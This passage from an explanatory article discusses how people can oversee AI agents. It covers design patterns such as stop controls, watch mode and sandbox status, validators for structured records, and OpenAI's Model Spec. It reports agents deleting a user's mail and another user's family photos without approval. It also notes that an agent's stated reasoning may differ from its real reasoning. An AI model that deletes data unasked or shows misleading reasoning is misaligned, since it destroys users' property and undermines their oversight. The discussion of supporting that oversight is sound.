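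Researchers examined 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns that regulators could require. The table summarises the patterns and the difficulties the researchers see in them.

| Pattern | What the user can do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Follow the agent's steps live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not be the real reasoning, and too much detail is overwhelming |
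| Interruption and takeover | Stop the agent or do a step themselves | The agent may be partway through an action |
| Watch mode | Supervise the agent while it handles sensitive information | People may stop paying attention |
| Custom rules | Decide how the agent acts and when it needs approval | The agent may misapply an ambiguous rule |
| Editable memory | See and correct what the agent has inferred about them | Developers may bury the option in a menu |
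| Sandbox status | See whether the agent is still confined to a closed-off part of the computer | A poor measure may give false reassurance |

Two of these patterns, a stop control and a custom rule requiring approval, might have helped Summer Yue keep her agent from deleting her mail if ordinary software had enforced both.

Editable memory is the design most likely to help a user anticipate misses. If the owner of the example inbox finds the entry "rarely interested in mail from the letting agent", they can correct it before the lease arrives. This works only if the agent stores its inferences as readable text. In a system like Priority Inbox, the same inference would be spread over many numerical weights.

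Visible steps mainly help people audit an agent, and a plan shown in advance also helps them predict it. But the steps, like a complete log, can leave out the lease. The spreadsheet tool PISTA also improved people's understanding much more than their results. Feng and colleagues did not test whether their patterns help users, and they recommend testing them to catch any that backfire.

They suggest that regulators start with the patterns companies have the least commercial reason to offer. Many developers already display an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show whether the sandbox is intact. By the same argument, regulators could require agents to show what they left out, which is not one of the six patterns. Companies have little reason to offer this because it draws attention to their products' mistakes.

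### Documents that people and agents can both read

People can check an agent's changes more easily if the agent works on something they can read. *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues for software built around a structured record of the work. For a product strategy, the record would hold the goals, risks, owners and decisions, and the software would generate slides or memos from it. Agents would edit the record directly instead of clicking through menus. Programs called validators would check the edited record for errors and gaps, and people would compare it with the old version before approving the change.

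In the invented inbox, the record could list each message's sender, request, and any deadline, and whether the message is on the to-do list. A validator could then apply a fixed rule that every message naming a weekday must be on the list or have a stated reason for being left out. Two of the six messages name a weekday. The slides for Thursday are on the list, but the lease to sign by Friday is not, so the validator would warn the user about it.

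This restores some error detection without requiring the user to open "Other". But the validator catches only the kinds of omission someone anticipated. It would miss a lease that had to be signed "by the end of the month", or one whose deadline was in an attachment the software couldn't read. A broader rule would catch more but also produce more unnecessary warnings.

Comparing versions helps with auditing only if people read the changes, and the essay has no measurements of how well they do this. It acknowledges that many applications already have structured files, but argues that these were built to serve the human interface, whereas in the new kind of software the structure would come first.

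### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants from its models in the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

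*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the previous one. OpenAI wants models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and to ask for clarification when needed. They must not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A model may point out that a user could regret a choice, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision already made. An agent that is fairly sure Yue would approve a deletion therefore still has to wait for her approval.

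In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) also told models to take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. One of its examples of a misunderstanding was an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Four months later, another company's agent deleted Davidov's family photos after he asked it to organise a desktop.

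The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. But OpenAI also made the principle "Control and communicate side effects" something users can override, which nobody could before. This lets a user tell an agent to tidy a folder without reporting every file. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

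Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. Under a new section on oversight, they should also make their actions legible, support correction and shutdown, and make errors and risks visible.

The guidance on context may work against this. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use information about the user "silently or naturally" when possible. This improves conversation, since few people want a reminder of their history in every answer. But if the model ranks the lease lower because of a stored memory and doesn't mention it, the user won't know there is a memory to correct.

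OpenAI has also replaced some rules with judgment in the Spec itself. In 2025 it explained that stated defaults make a model more predictable than having it work everything out from general principles. In 2026 it retired most of its detailed style guidance, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. The answers may suit users better, but users can now look up fewer of the defaults.

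Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, it emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. A user can check what the model did against a rule such as "do not get around a prohibition". A description of good character may guide a model better where no rule applies, but people can more easily disagree about whether a particular action fits it.

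Neither document guarantees what the software will do the way a confirmation box does. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Even a model that followed the spec perfectly could not report that it had lost an instruction if nothing in its remaining context mentioned it. OpenAI noted in 2025 that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model still has access to. The software around the model could show them, for instance by greying out the parts of the chat that the model no longer has.

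Duties to be honest and to report errors are similarly hard to apply to omissions. A model can flag uncertainty about the lease, but if it is confident that the lease doesn't matter, it has no uncertainty or detected error to report. Every sentence in its summary of the other messages can still be true.

A more specific duty would be for the model to describe what it left out. With six messages, it could add, "Not listed: a shoe sale and a message from your letting agent," and the user would spot the mistake immediately. With 2,000 messages, it would have to group them, and a line such as "37 messages from businesses" would hide the letting agent's message again.

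Developers can measure how often a model omits important items by planting some in a test inbox. If they add 50 messages with deadlines and the model lists 45, its recall for those messages is 90%. The developers already know what the model should have found, unlike the lawyers who sample discarded documents. The result applies only to the kinds of message they thought to plant.
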